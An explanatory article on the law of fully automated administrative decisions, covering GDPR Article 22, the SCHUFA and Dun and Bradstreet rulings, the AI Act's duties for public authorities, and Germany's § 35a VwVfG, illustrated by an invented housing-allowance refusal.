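# Fully Automated Decisions by the State and Who Answers for Them in Administrative Law

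## What an administrative decision is, and what changes when a machine makes it

An administrative decision is a binding ruling by a public authority on a particular person's rights or duties. Examples include tax assessments, building permits, passport refusals and driving licence withdrawals. German and Spanish law call such a decision an administrative act. The authority is usually a ministry, an agency or a municipality, but a private company also counts as one when the law gives it public powers. Unlike a contract, the decision doesn't require the agreement of the person it addresses. If nobody challenges it in time, it normally stands, even when it is wrong.

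Because the power is so one-sided, administrative law attaches conditions to it. Details vary between countries, but *The Administration and You* (2024) sets out much of what European countries have in common. It is a handbook from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which nearly all European states belong. Five of its requirements matter most here. The authority needs a legal basis, meaning a rule that allows this kind of decision, and it must use that rule for its proper purpose. (The handbook's example of misuse is a mayor who refuses a bar licence to protect the mayor's own bar.) It must be the competent authority, the body to which the law assigned the power. Before it rules against someone, it must hold a hearing, in writing or in person, in which it discloses the facts and legal grounds it means to rely on and lets the person respond. It must give reasons for the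 decision and explain how and by when the person can appeal. Finally, a court must be able to review the result.

A benefit refusal shows why that review has to come from outside the authority. Ms Tsfayo asked the London Borough of Hammersmith and Fulham for backdated housing and council tax benefit, and said she had never received letters about renewing her claim. Neither the borough nor its own review board accepted this, and the High Court declined to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, because the board was not independent of the borough. But Article 6 does not cover tax disputes, as the Council of Europe notes. This matters for automation because many authorities automate in tax. Access to a court in those disputes depends on other law, mostly national.

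### Bound decisions, discretion and margin of appreciation

In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once the authority has established the facts. If a statute grants an allowance to every resident parent of a child under sixteen, the office checks residence and the child's age but has no discretion over the outcome.

Discretion is the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. If the statute adds that the office "may" waive repayment of an allowance it paid by mistake, the office can lawfully waive everything, waive half or insist on the full sum. *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, also counts the choice whether to act at all as discretion.

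A margin of appreciation applies at an earlier step, when the authority decides whether a vaguely worded condition is met. In Germany, an examiner who marks a paper "satisfactory" has such a margin, and a court will check the marking for certain errors but will not re-mark the paper. *Scope and limits of the margin of appreciation exercised by administrative judges* (2025), a speech from Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, lists further cases, including some expert bodies and some economic or social forecasts. These are all exceptions that need a specific justification. Ordinarily, a German court decides for itself what a vague term means and whether it fits the facts. So a decision can be bound and still require judgement, for instance about whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing a deadline.

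Most European legal systems do not separate the two kinds of freedom in this way, according to an ACA-Europe questionnaire. The European Court of Human Rights uses the phrase "margin of appreciation" differently, to mean the leeway it leaves to states.

### Degrees and kinds of automation

In partial automation a machine prepares, scores or recommends, and an official issues the decision. In full automation no official takes part in the individual case. Legislation relies on this distinction, but Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, calls a distinction of this sort somewhat artificial in practice. An official who lacks the time or expertise to question a recommendation may leave the outcome to the machine, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, makes this more likely.

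Automated systems also differ in how they reach an answer. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, such as "if income exceeds the limit, refuse", and gives the same output for the same input. A learning system derives its decision rule from data, for example from old files in which investigators did or did not find fraud. Nobody has to specify in advance how much each factor counts, and the rule may change when the authority retrains the system. A more sophisticated system is not necessarily more automated, since a learning system may only sort files for an official, while simple software can run without one. *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compares eleven legal systems and finds that authorities use automation mainly for data analysis and inspections, and that fully automated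 decisions remain relatively uncommon.

### One refusal, decided twice

In an invented case, a statute grants a housing allowance to tenants whose "regular income" is below €1,800 a month. Anna Berg, a warehouse worker, applies. The wage register shows that she received €1,950 in March, but €250 of that was back pay for January.

An official opens the file, sees the figure and writes to Berg that a refusal is likely. Berg sends in her payslip. The official reads it, concludes that back pay is regular income because it rewards ordinary work, and refuses the claim in a letter that gives this reason. The official may be wrong about the law, but the office has met its duties up to this point, and Berg knows what to argue in court.

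Now the office replaces the official with a rule-based program, and the outcome is identical. The program reads €1,950 from the register, compares it with €1,800 and issues a refusal the same night: "Your income exceeds the limit."

The legal basis for an automated decision is a modest problem. The benefit statute still supports the refusal itself, and the new question is whether a power to decide includes a power to decide without an official. Wolswinkel observes that the law often does not exclude automation, which one might read as tacit consent. Ferrari Zumbini reports a similar presumption in the United Kingdom, where authorities may use algorithms under their ordinary powers unless human rights law, data protection law or the common law prevents it. Other countries require express permission, which a legislature can add in a sentence if it is missing.

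A statute can also address the problem of competence by declaring the program's output to be the office's decision, but somebody still has to decide that "regular income" means the monthly figure in the register, back pay included. An official used to decide that for Berg with her payslip at hand, whereas a programmer has now decided it for every applicant, perhaps at an outside contractor and perhaps without noticing that it was a legal question. For this reason, some of the scholars Wolswinkel reviews regard full automation as a hidden delegation of public power. They would accept it only where officials can show that they exercised real oversight, looked at all the relevant data and had the authority to change the result.

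Automation weakens the hearing most. The program has no field for Berg's explanation and does not wait for one. The Council of Europe insists that people must be able to present facts and arguments even when the algorithm cannot process them, so the office needs another way to receive them. In practice, an official would probably have to take the case out of the automated run, and the decision would then no longer be fully automated. The office could instead hear Berg afterwards, if she objects. Wolswinkel notes a debate over whether an accurate enough system could make up for the lack of a prior hearing. Berg's case is a reason to doubt that it could, because the figure in the register is accurate and the program's error, if there is one, comes from something the figure leaves out.

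Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, reports wide agreement among scholars and in leading court rulings that using AI limits or diminishes the safeguards for the people directly affected. This is truer of refusals than of grants, since a tenant who gets the full allowance has little need of a hearing. The Council of Europe sees a benefit when authorities use data they already hold to pay people who would never have applied.

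A rule-based program can provide reasons for its decisions, but someone has to write them. "Your income exceeds the limit" leaves out the one point Berg could contest, the treatment of back pay. The Council of Europe asks for the logic behind both the algorithm and the decision in the specific case, and says a generic account of how the software works is not enough.

A learning system makes this much harder. Suppose the office refuses Berg because a model trained on old fraud files gives her a high risk score. She would learn little from the source code, because the model's weights came from the data. Even a full account of the score would describe a correlation, such as that applicants with fluctuating pay more often turned out to be cheating, while under the statute the decision depends on her income. An authority that relies on irrelevant factors acts beyond its powers, so a more candid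 explanation would make it clearer that the refusal was unlawful.

Courts can still formally review automated decisions, and for a bound decision this works fairly well in practice, because the judge can work out the right answer from the statute and the payslip without opening the program. Review is harder when the office has discretion. Suppose it "may" pay the allowance above the limit in cases of hardship. A court would then ask what the office weighed, and an office whose program never checked for hardship weighed nothing. English lawyers call this fettering a discretion. The Council of Europe advises authorities generally to avoid full automation where they have discretion. However, fixed policies make outcomes consistent and predictable, and according to the literature that Wolswinkel surveys, administrative law increasingly accepts them, provided that unusual cases can still get an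 exception. A program that passed every hardship claim to an official might satisfy both sides.

A program's mistakes can also affect more people than an official's. An official who misreads "regular income" gets their own cases wrong, whereas the same mistake in the program affects every tenant with back pay. Courts mostly review one decision at a time, so even if Berg wins, the program may refuse the next tenant on the same ground. Wolswinkel also sees a risk that judges without technical expertise will defer to the authority.

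### Three senses of "who answers"

If Berg asks who answers for her refusal, she may want to know whose act it legally is. The rule of attribution settles this by treating a machine's output as the act of a particular authority or official. The Council of Europe reasons that nobody can hold a machine accountable, so the law should treat automated decisions as if public officials had made them and hold the authority fully responsible. Berg then has a responsible body, an authority she can bring her challenge against, but not yet anyone who understands what happened.

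She may instead want to know who must explain the refusal and defend it. This duty also falls on the authority, but the knowledge needed to fulfil it may lie with the software's developer. Ferrari Zumbini found a mix of public and private developers in every legal system examined, though those in the United Kingdom were almost exclusively private. According to the Council of Europe, an authority that buys software must still give reasons for its decisions. The Council tells authorities to favour systems they can interpret and scrutinise, and to obtain enough technical documentation to do so. An authority that signed a poor contract may be legally required to explain a decision but unable to do so.

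Or she may be asking who pays, and who faces discipline. State liability is a public authority's duty to compensate loss caused by its action. It usually requires unlawful or negligent conduct and a direct causal link to the loss, so a wrongful refusal does not automatically lead to damages. This liability stays with the authority even when an outside supplier is involved. The personal liability of officials is separate, and some legal systems distinguish an official's own fault from an error of the service. The Council of Europe favours letting the injured person sue the authority directly, while both the person and the authority may also proceed against the official. The claim against the authority remains when a program makes the decision. A claim against an official may be harder to establish, since no official handled Berg's file and the person who approved the software's specification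 may have acted with reasonable care.

Disciplinary action can also stop short of senior officials. In June 2022, local authorities in the Chinese province of Henan assigned red COVID-19 health codes, which barred travel, to hundreds of people who planned to protest over a banking fraud. Ferrari Zumbini recounts that some mid-level officials were disciplined, but the investigation attributed no responsibility to senior ones. There were culprits to find in that case because people had manipulated the system on purpose, whereas an honest programming error may have no culprit.

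### The missing definition

Legislatures have rarely defined automated decisions. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes a 2026 comparison of eleven legal systems, for which national experts answered a common questionnaire with seven hypothetical cases. Most of the eleven had no statutory definition of an automated administrative decision. Spain is the clear exception, and Germany is a partial one because its Administrative Procedure Act restricts fully automated acts without defining them. Elsewhere, Ferrari Zumbini found, lawmakers have tended to see the technology as one more tool of administration. France and Italy have relied largely on case law, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom on non-binding guidance, and Estonia applies its ordinary procedural guarantees to human and automated decisions alike.

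In Wolswinkel's survey from early 2022, nine of 24 responding European states had legislation on automated administrative decisions. The survey counted any such legislation, including provisions adopted to comply with data protection law, so the nine may include states that regulate automated decisions without defining them.

Without a definition, Berg would still have the right to a hearing, to reasons and to challenge the decision in court, because those rights apply to administrative decisions in general. But it would be unclear when any special rules on automation apply. Suppose an official approves four hundred of the program's refusals in one morning with a single click. A Spanish court could use the text of a statute to decide whether an official took part. In most of the other systems, judges would have to work out the test themselves.

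## European Union law: Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act

European Union data protection law supplies part of the missing test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied directly in every member state since May 2018, to public authorities as well as companies. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 adds duties for organisations that build and use AI systems, but as of December 2026 most of the duties that matter to a benefits office do not yet apply.

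### What Article 22 covers

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on EU law, reads the article's right "not to be subject to" such decisions as a prohibition in principle, rather than a right that a person has to claim. An office that issues fully automated refusals without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no claimant objects.

A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks the prohibition into three conditions: a decision about an individual, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. Anna Berg's refusal meets the first condition. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a sole trader can invoke Article 22 against a fully automated tax assessment, but a limited company cannot.

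The refusal also has a legal effect, since it denies Berg a statutory allowance. Guidelines on automated decisions, adopted by Europe's data protection authorities in 2018, give the denial of housing benefit as an example. Steps before the decision are harder to classify. In France, campaign groups have gone to court over scores that the family-benefits fund uses to choose households for checks, and the parties dispute, among other things, whether Article 22 covers such scores.

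The word "solely" in Article 22 causes the most trouble. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which means that the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An authority therefore cannot escape the prohibition by having somebody click a button, as a literal reading of "solely" would allow. By this test, the four hundred refusals that an official approved with a single click were solely automated. The guidelines leave open how much attention each file needs. Ten minutes is presumably enough for a simple claim, but nobody has said whether forty seconds is enough. The guidelines also do not bind courts.

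Article 22 probably covers rule-based refusals however simple the software, including Berg's program, which only compares two numbers. Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory introduction, leaves some doubt because it describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. But the article itself refers to automated processing "including profiling", so profiling is only one of the kinds it covers. The guidelines treat a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an automated decision that need not involve profiling.

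### The exception for national law

Article 22 has three exceptions, which allow a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities depend almost entirely on the third, because a benefit such as a housing allowance is not a contract, and consent is hardly free when refusing may mean going without the allowance.

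Under Article 22, it is difficult to read a benefit statute that does not mention automation as tacitly permitting it, because such a statute neither authorises automated decisions nor lays down safeguards for them. Recital 71 goes further than the article by referring to law that "expressly" authorises the decision, and it includes the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose.

The article is less clear about what the safeguards must be. For decisions based on a contract or consent, it guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view, and a way to contest the decision. For decisions that national law authorises, it requires only "suitable measures". A legislature could conclude that it may omit human intervention. The CJEU largely resolved this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that suitable measures under national law include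 at least the same three rights. The controller, the body that determines why and how personal data are processed, must also use sound statistical methods and keep the risk of error low.

None of this requires a hearing before the decision. A statute can let the program refuse Berg overnight and offer her a review by an official afterwards, as long as the official can actually change the result. This may be acceptable when a tax refund arrives three weeks late, but it is a much weaker protection for a tenant who can't pay the rent in the meantime.

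A national law that authorises automated decisions must also respect the GDPR's ordinary rules on lawful processing. *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a set of lawyer's headnotes on the case, stresses that a member state may not settle in advance the balancing of interests that the GDPR requires. Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Disability benefit claims are hard to decide without health data, so automated decisions on them need one of these additional bases.

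### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA came from private lending, but it in effect raised the question of whether Article 22 can apply to partial automation, in which an official acts on a machine's score.

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. It groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts from the group's past behaviour whether that person will repay a loan. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman, called OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner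 of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ sued.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw a gap in the rules on automated decisions. If only the lender "decides", SCHUFA owes no explanation under those rules, because it has made no decision. The lender owes the person an explanation but cannot give one, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The CJEU agreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that treating the score as mere preparation would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22".

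The SCHUFA ruling could cover many partially automated decisions if it is applied to the state. Suppose a central fraud unit sends the housing office a risk score for each applicant, and the office refuses nearly everyone above 80, with an official signing each letter. Under SCHUFA, the fraud unit's score would probably count as the decision, so the unit would need a law that authorises the scoring. A law that covers only the use of scores may not be enough. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision on credit scores for this reason.

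If the housing office calculates the score itself, the analogy with SCHUFA is looser. There is no third party, and the office can explain its own score, so the gap that worried the Wiesbaden court does not arise. The concern about circumvention remains, because whether Article 22 applied would still depend on the signature. A court would probably not treat the signature as decisive here either, but SCHUFA does not settle the question.

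The ruling's test is hard to apply because it depends on how strongly an official relied on a score, which is a matter of degree. The file shows whether an official took part in the case, but a claimant who has seen only one refusal cannot measure that reliance. The CJEU did not have to measure it because, as Verfassungsblog points out, the judges adopted the Wiesbaden court's description that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Other claimants will have to prove something like this themselves. Even good statistics can mislead, because officials who follow the score in 97% of cases may be deferring to it, or may have checked each file and found the score right. (Research on how people actually treat such scores is discussed later, with the evidence on human reviewers.) The ruling also creates a problem for scoring bodies, whose legal position now depends on what their customers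 do with the score.

This objection is strong on the question of proof, but it overstates how clear the old test was. The purely formal test was clear mainly because an authority could satisfy it so easily. Once human involvement has to be meaningful, a signature in the file is no longer enough, and a court must ask what the official actually did. The GDPR also reduces the claimant's burden by requiring the controller to be able to demonstrate that its processing is lawful. An authority that claims its officials exercise their own judgment should have records to show it, including how often they depart from the score and why. Without them, it has weak grounds for objecting that the test is vague.

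### Dun and Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

A person subject to an automated decision can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month based on an automated credit assessment by Dun and Bradstreet Austria. The customer won an order for disclosure, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce it because they thought the company had already disclosed enough.

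The Court held that the person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the particular result. Neither a formula nor a complete description of every computing step meets this standard, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

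That would help Berg a great deal. The office would have to tell her that the program used her March wages of €1,950, and that without the €250 of back pay she would have been €100 below the limit, so she would know exactly what to contest. A learning system's decision can still be explained this way, but much less definitely. If a model uses eighty inputs, thousands of changes might reverse the result, and the Court did not say which of them the controller should mention. Some would be useless to the person ("if you were eleven years older"), and others could mislead because the inputs depend on one another.

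Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. If a company says disclosure would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. A member state may not exclude access in every case involving a trade secret, as an Austrian provision did. So an office that bought its software cannot simply refer Berg to the supplier's confidentiality clause.

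To use this right, Berg has to ask for the explanation. The office has a month to reply, which it can extend by two months in complex cases. In Germany the usual period for objecting to an administrative decision is also one month, so she may have to object before she knows why the program refused her. The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so if an official was meaningfully involved, Berg has to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons.

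### The AI Act's duties for public authorities

The AI Act covers some cases that Article 22 does not. It is modelled on product safety law and divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. A housing office that buys a system is a deployer, while one that builds and uses its own is both provider and deployer.

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and several are classic tasks of the state: assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, granting or reclaiming them, examining asylum and visa applications, deciding on admission to schools and universities, and various forms of policing. Tax assessments, building permits and vehicle registration are not on the list. The omission of tax is a large one, since it is among the areas that authorities automate most.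 The Act's recitals add that systems for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement systems.

A listed use can also fall outside the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming forms. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider itself assesses whether the risk is significant and must document that assessment.

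Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not require anyone to approve individual decisions, except in certain cases of biometric identification. A fully automated benefits system could therefore comply if competent staff monitored it and could intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR and national law determine whether the system may decide without an official.

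Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an authority that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people that it uses the system to make or support decisions about them. Public authorities may use a high-risk system only if it appears in the EU's database.

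Before first using a system, a public authority must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The authority must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer, how human oversight will work, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets authorities reuse the relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but offices may copy an assessment written about data and give little thought to other effects, such as those on people's housing.

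Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to a clear explanation from the authority, as deployer, of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the authority based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the person believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, it covers decisions in which an official was meaningfully involved. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so its main use will be in partial automation. The Act does not give Berg compensation, which is a matter for state liability and, if the software was defective, product liability law.

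### Why simple programs may fall outside the Act

All these duties apply only to AI systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. According to the recitals, the definition should not cover systems that execute operations automatically under rules defined solely by people. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions.

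Berg's program does that and infers nothing in the Act's sense. Assessing eligibility for benefits is on the high-risk list, but the program probably isn't an AI system, so the office owes her no impact assessment or explanation under the Act. The same is true of much of the software authorities use to calculate taxes, pensions and child benefits, although its errors can be just as damaging as those of a learning system.

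The definition of AI covers more than systems that learn. It includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and the Commission's guidelines give early medical expert systems as an example, although people encoded the knowledge in them. Regulation 2026/1744 supports this reading. It includes expert and knowledge-based systems in a list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify systems, and elsewhere it provides for high-risk systems that involve no training of models. Neither provision extends the definition, since both concern systems that already count as AI, but they make it hard to argue that a system always falls outside the definition if people wrote its rules.

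Many systems are hard to classify under the AI Act. A benefits system might have six thousand rules and a reasoning engine that combines them into conclusions nobody wrote down individually. Lawyers could disagree about whether this is an expert system or a very long list of instructions. An authority that wants to avoid the Act has some incentive to call its software a list of instructions. Article 22 of the GDPR does not make this distinction and covers both, so long as no official is meaningfully involved.

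### The position in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The part on the AI Act became Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The part on the GDPR is still under negotiation.

| Rule | Position for public authorities |
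|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR and the right to an explanation | Apply in full |
| AI Act bans, including certain forms of social scoring | Apply since February 2025 |
| Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act, for uses in Annex III | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for systems already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Applies formally since 2 August 2026, probably without effect until December 2027 |

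The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. For authorities, the 2030 deadline may matter more than the 2027 one. Whether it applies depends on when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market. A housing office that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and does not change its design would have until August 2030 to comply, and so would a neighbouring office that installs the same model in 2029.

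A court would probably reject Berg's claim to an explanation under Article 86 for now. Berg could argue that the right has existed since August 2026, because the legislature did not postpone the chapter of the Act that contains Article 86. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The transitional rule also counts against Berg, because it exempts systems already on the market before that date unless somebody significantly changes their design afterwards.

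The amendments made two smaller changes that already apply. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI is now a duty to take measures that support their understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Authorities may also process sensitive data under strict conditions to look for bias, even in systems that are not on the high-risk list. The European Union cited tools for assessing permit and licence applications as an example of where bias can restrict people's rights, but it did not require anyone to look for it.

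The omnibus has not changed Article 22. The Commission proposed to turn the right into a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and to relax the exception for contracts. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states had apparently dropped these changes from their first compromise text. The member states settled their negotiating position later, on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but the European Parliament must also agree. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported four days later that Parliament had no position yet. In mid-November, the page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR amendments as planned.

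Even the Commission's version would have changed little for public authorities. It kept both the exception for decisions that national law authorises and the requirement of safeguards, so each member state would still have decided how far its offices may automate.

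## Germany: full automation only by statute and without discretion

Germany set its own limits on full automation before the GDPR applied. Since 1 January 2017, § 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) has allowed authorities to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. A legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *§ 35a VwVfG*).

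The rule was a by-product of a tax reform. The federal government wanted tax offices to issue assessments without an official's involvement, and in May 2016 the finance committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, proposed similar rules for the rest of the administration. This required two more rules because Germany has three codes of administrative procedure: the VwVfG, the Tax Code (Abgabenordnung, AO) and the Tenth Book of the Social Code (SGB X). According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, there are three because the finance and social ministries insisted on keeping their own codes when the VwVfG was being drafted.

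The sixteen federal states also have their own procedure acts. *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* (Ludwigs and Velling 2023) lists seven states that had copied § 35a and six whose acts refer to the federal one. Bavaria has a different rule. Bremen and Thuringia had none, and Ludwigs and Velling conclude that full automation is probably unlawful in those two states because Article 22 of the GDPR requires a law that authorises it. Bremen's constitution has declared since 1947 that people rank above technology and machines.

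In German doctrine, the line between partial and full automation depends largely on whether an official or a program establishes the facts. In partial automation, an official typically gathers the facts and a machine applies the rules. In full automation, the program also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. A decision is still fully automated if a clerk posts the letter, or corrects an address and sends the file back into the automated run. But if an office passes every refusal to an official, those refusals are not fully automated, even though the program grants the other claims alone.

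### The two conditions

The permission can be in a statute, a regulation or a municipal by-law, and it does not have to mention § 35a. An internal instruction is not enough, so an office cannot authorise itself. Where the automated decisions are essential to people's fundamental rights, the constitution requires parliament to give the permission in a statute.

One reason for leaving the choice to lawmakers is that they should identify the procedures that suit automation. Ludwigs and Velling add that once a program runs a procedure, somebody has to code every amendment to the law, which can take a long time in a complex system. Only the body that makes the rules may decide to accept that delay.

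The second condition limits § 35a to bound decisions, which leave the authority no discretion. The finance committee reasoned that exercising discretion and judging an individual situation both require an act of human will. Ludwigs and Velling see a more practical reason behind the limit, that automatic systems cannot, at least so far, do justice to the individual case. Better systems could overcome this practical objection, but they would still lack a human will.

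Neither condition binds the legislature, because more specific law takes precedence over the VwVfG. A statute on building permits, for example, could allow automated discretionary decisions, within the limits of the constitution and EU law. The second condition therefore binds authorities but serves only as a warning to lawmakers.

### Does an administrative act need a human will?

In its remark about human will, the committee took up a dispute that began in the 1950s, when authorities started using mainframe computers for mass procedures. German law defines an administrative act as, among other things, a sovereign measure. Critics, starting with Karl Zeidler in 1959, argued that a measure requires a human will, which a machine does not have.

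If Anna Berg's automated refusal were not an administrative act, the one-month period for objecting to it would never start, and the refusal could not become final. But her neighbour's automated grant would not be an administrative act either, so the neighbour could not rely on it.

Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that there is a will behind the output, because the responsible officials decided to hand the procedure over to the machine. Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing. Bull's argument works well as a rule of attribution, since it explains why the refusal is the housing office's decision. It is less persuasive to anyone who thinks an authority must form its will about the particular case, because the officials who approved the program knew nothing about Berg's case.

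German law treats a red traffic light as a general order, a kind of administrative act addressed to everyone in a certain situation. It binds the driver although no official decided at that moment to stop the car. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention a more recent example, the motorway speed limits that algorithms set in real time. One can object to comparing traffic lights with benefit decisions, because a traffic light does not rule on anyone's personal claim.

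Deemed permits concern personal claims. Under § 42a VwVfG, where a sector statute provides for it, an applicant automatically has the permit if the authority fails to decide in time. Nobody intended to grant it, and perhaps nobody opened the file. This is a slightly weaker reply to Zeidler than it seems, because the permit arises from a legal fiction under which everyone must act as if the authority had decided. The example shows that a legislature can dispense with an official's will to decide, but leaves open whether an authority could do so without a statute.

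Since 2017 that question has had little practical importance, because § 35a expressly recognises administrative acts issued without human involvement. In Australia, by contrast, a court has required a mental process. Ludwigs and Velling consider the old dispute over the definition settled but the related constitutional problem unresolved. German constitutional doctrine often requires an unbroken chain of legitimation from the voters to each exercise of public power, and it is unclear how a program fits into a chain made of people.

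### Tax law and social law

The tax and social codes do not impose the first condition. Under § 155(4) AO, tax offices may issue and correct assessments entirely by automated means, using the data they hold and the taxpayer's own statements, unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. § 31a SGB X gives the social administration nearly the same power. The tax rule covers only the assessment procedure, while the social rule covers every kind of administrative act under that code, such as adjusting current benefits in thousands of identical cases.

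German housing allowance belongs to social law, so § 31a SGB X would govern Berg's claim. The office could automate the decision without further permission, provided nothing in her case called for an official to handle it.

This test is looser than § 35a on permission, but it can exclude more decisions because of their content. The finance committee explained that an official must handle a case under § 31a if it involves discretion or a margin of appreciation, or if a machine cannot apply the statutory condition to the facts. The term "regular income" gives the office no discretion, but whether it includes back pay may be the kind of question the committee meant. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that such open wording can adapt to technical progress. A drawback is that in a fully automated run, the program makes the first check for reasons to involve a person, and it can detect only those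 it has been programmed to detect.

### A tax return on its way through the system

The tax administration has done the most to address this drawback. If a nurse files her return through ELSTER, the online tax system, and deducts €3,800 for a training course, an official may review the return for any of three reasons.

The first is the risk management system, which § 88(5) AO allows tax offices to use. It searches the return for anomalies, and an official has to check what it flags. A nurse who claims a deduction of €3,800 cannot find out whether the system treats that as unusual for her salary, because the criteria are confidential. The secrecy is sensible in one respect, since people who knew the threshold could claim just below it. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system singles out certain groups of taxpayers, or whether it searches as thoroughly for overpayments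 as for underpayments.

Second, tax officials examine a random sample of returns, so an official may check the nurse's return even if the filter finds nothing wrong. The sample deters false claims and lets the administration learn what its filter misses. If officials saw only flagged returns, they could count the false alarms but not the errors the filter missed.

The third is the nurse herself. § 150(7) AO provides for a section or data field in which taxpayers can enter anything they think calls for an official. She might write that her employer refunded half the fee the following January and that she does not know which year the refund belongs to. The program then may not decide the case alone. This protects her more strongly than the filter because she, not the software, judges whether the case needs an official. It also comes before the decision, unlike the review that Article 22 of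 the GDPR guarantees. But it helps only people who notice the problem, and someone who doesn't realise that a refund matters will leave the field empty.

If none of the three applies, the program issues the assessment and no official reads the return. If any of them applies, an official examines the return. According to Ludwigs and Velling, it can then go back into the automated run if the official's check changed nothing that matters to the result. Otherwise a person finishes the case, and the assessment is no longer fully automated.

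The VwVfG and the social code do not provide for such a field. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find this understandable, because a single detailed rule would hardly suit the variety of procedures outside tax. That explains why the legislature did not prescribe one form for everybody, but not why it did not at least require each office to offer some way of reaching a person.

### Facts the program cannot detect

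The VwVfG instead requires authorities to take certain facts into account. German authorities must investigate the facts of a case themselves and may not simply rely on what the parties prove. In 2017 the legislature added a third sentence to § 24(1) VwVfG to make clear that this duty also applies when authorities use automatic systems. They must then consider a party's factual statements if these matter to the individual case and the automatic procedure would not pick them up. § 31a SGB X contains the same sentence.

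So if Berg writes on her application that €250 of her March wages was back pay, the office must take her case out of automated processing, at least until an official has decided whether the remark matters. Facts that cannot affect the outcome do not require this, since otherwise any comment would stop the automation.

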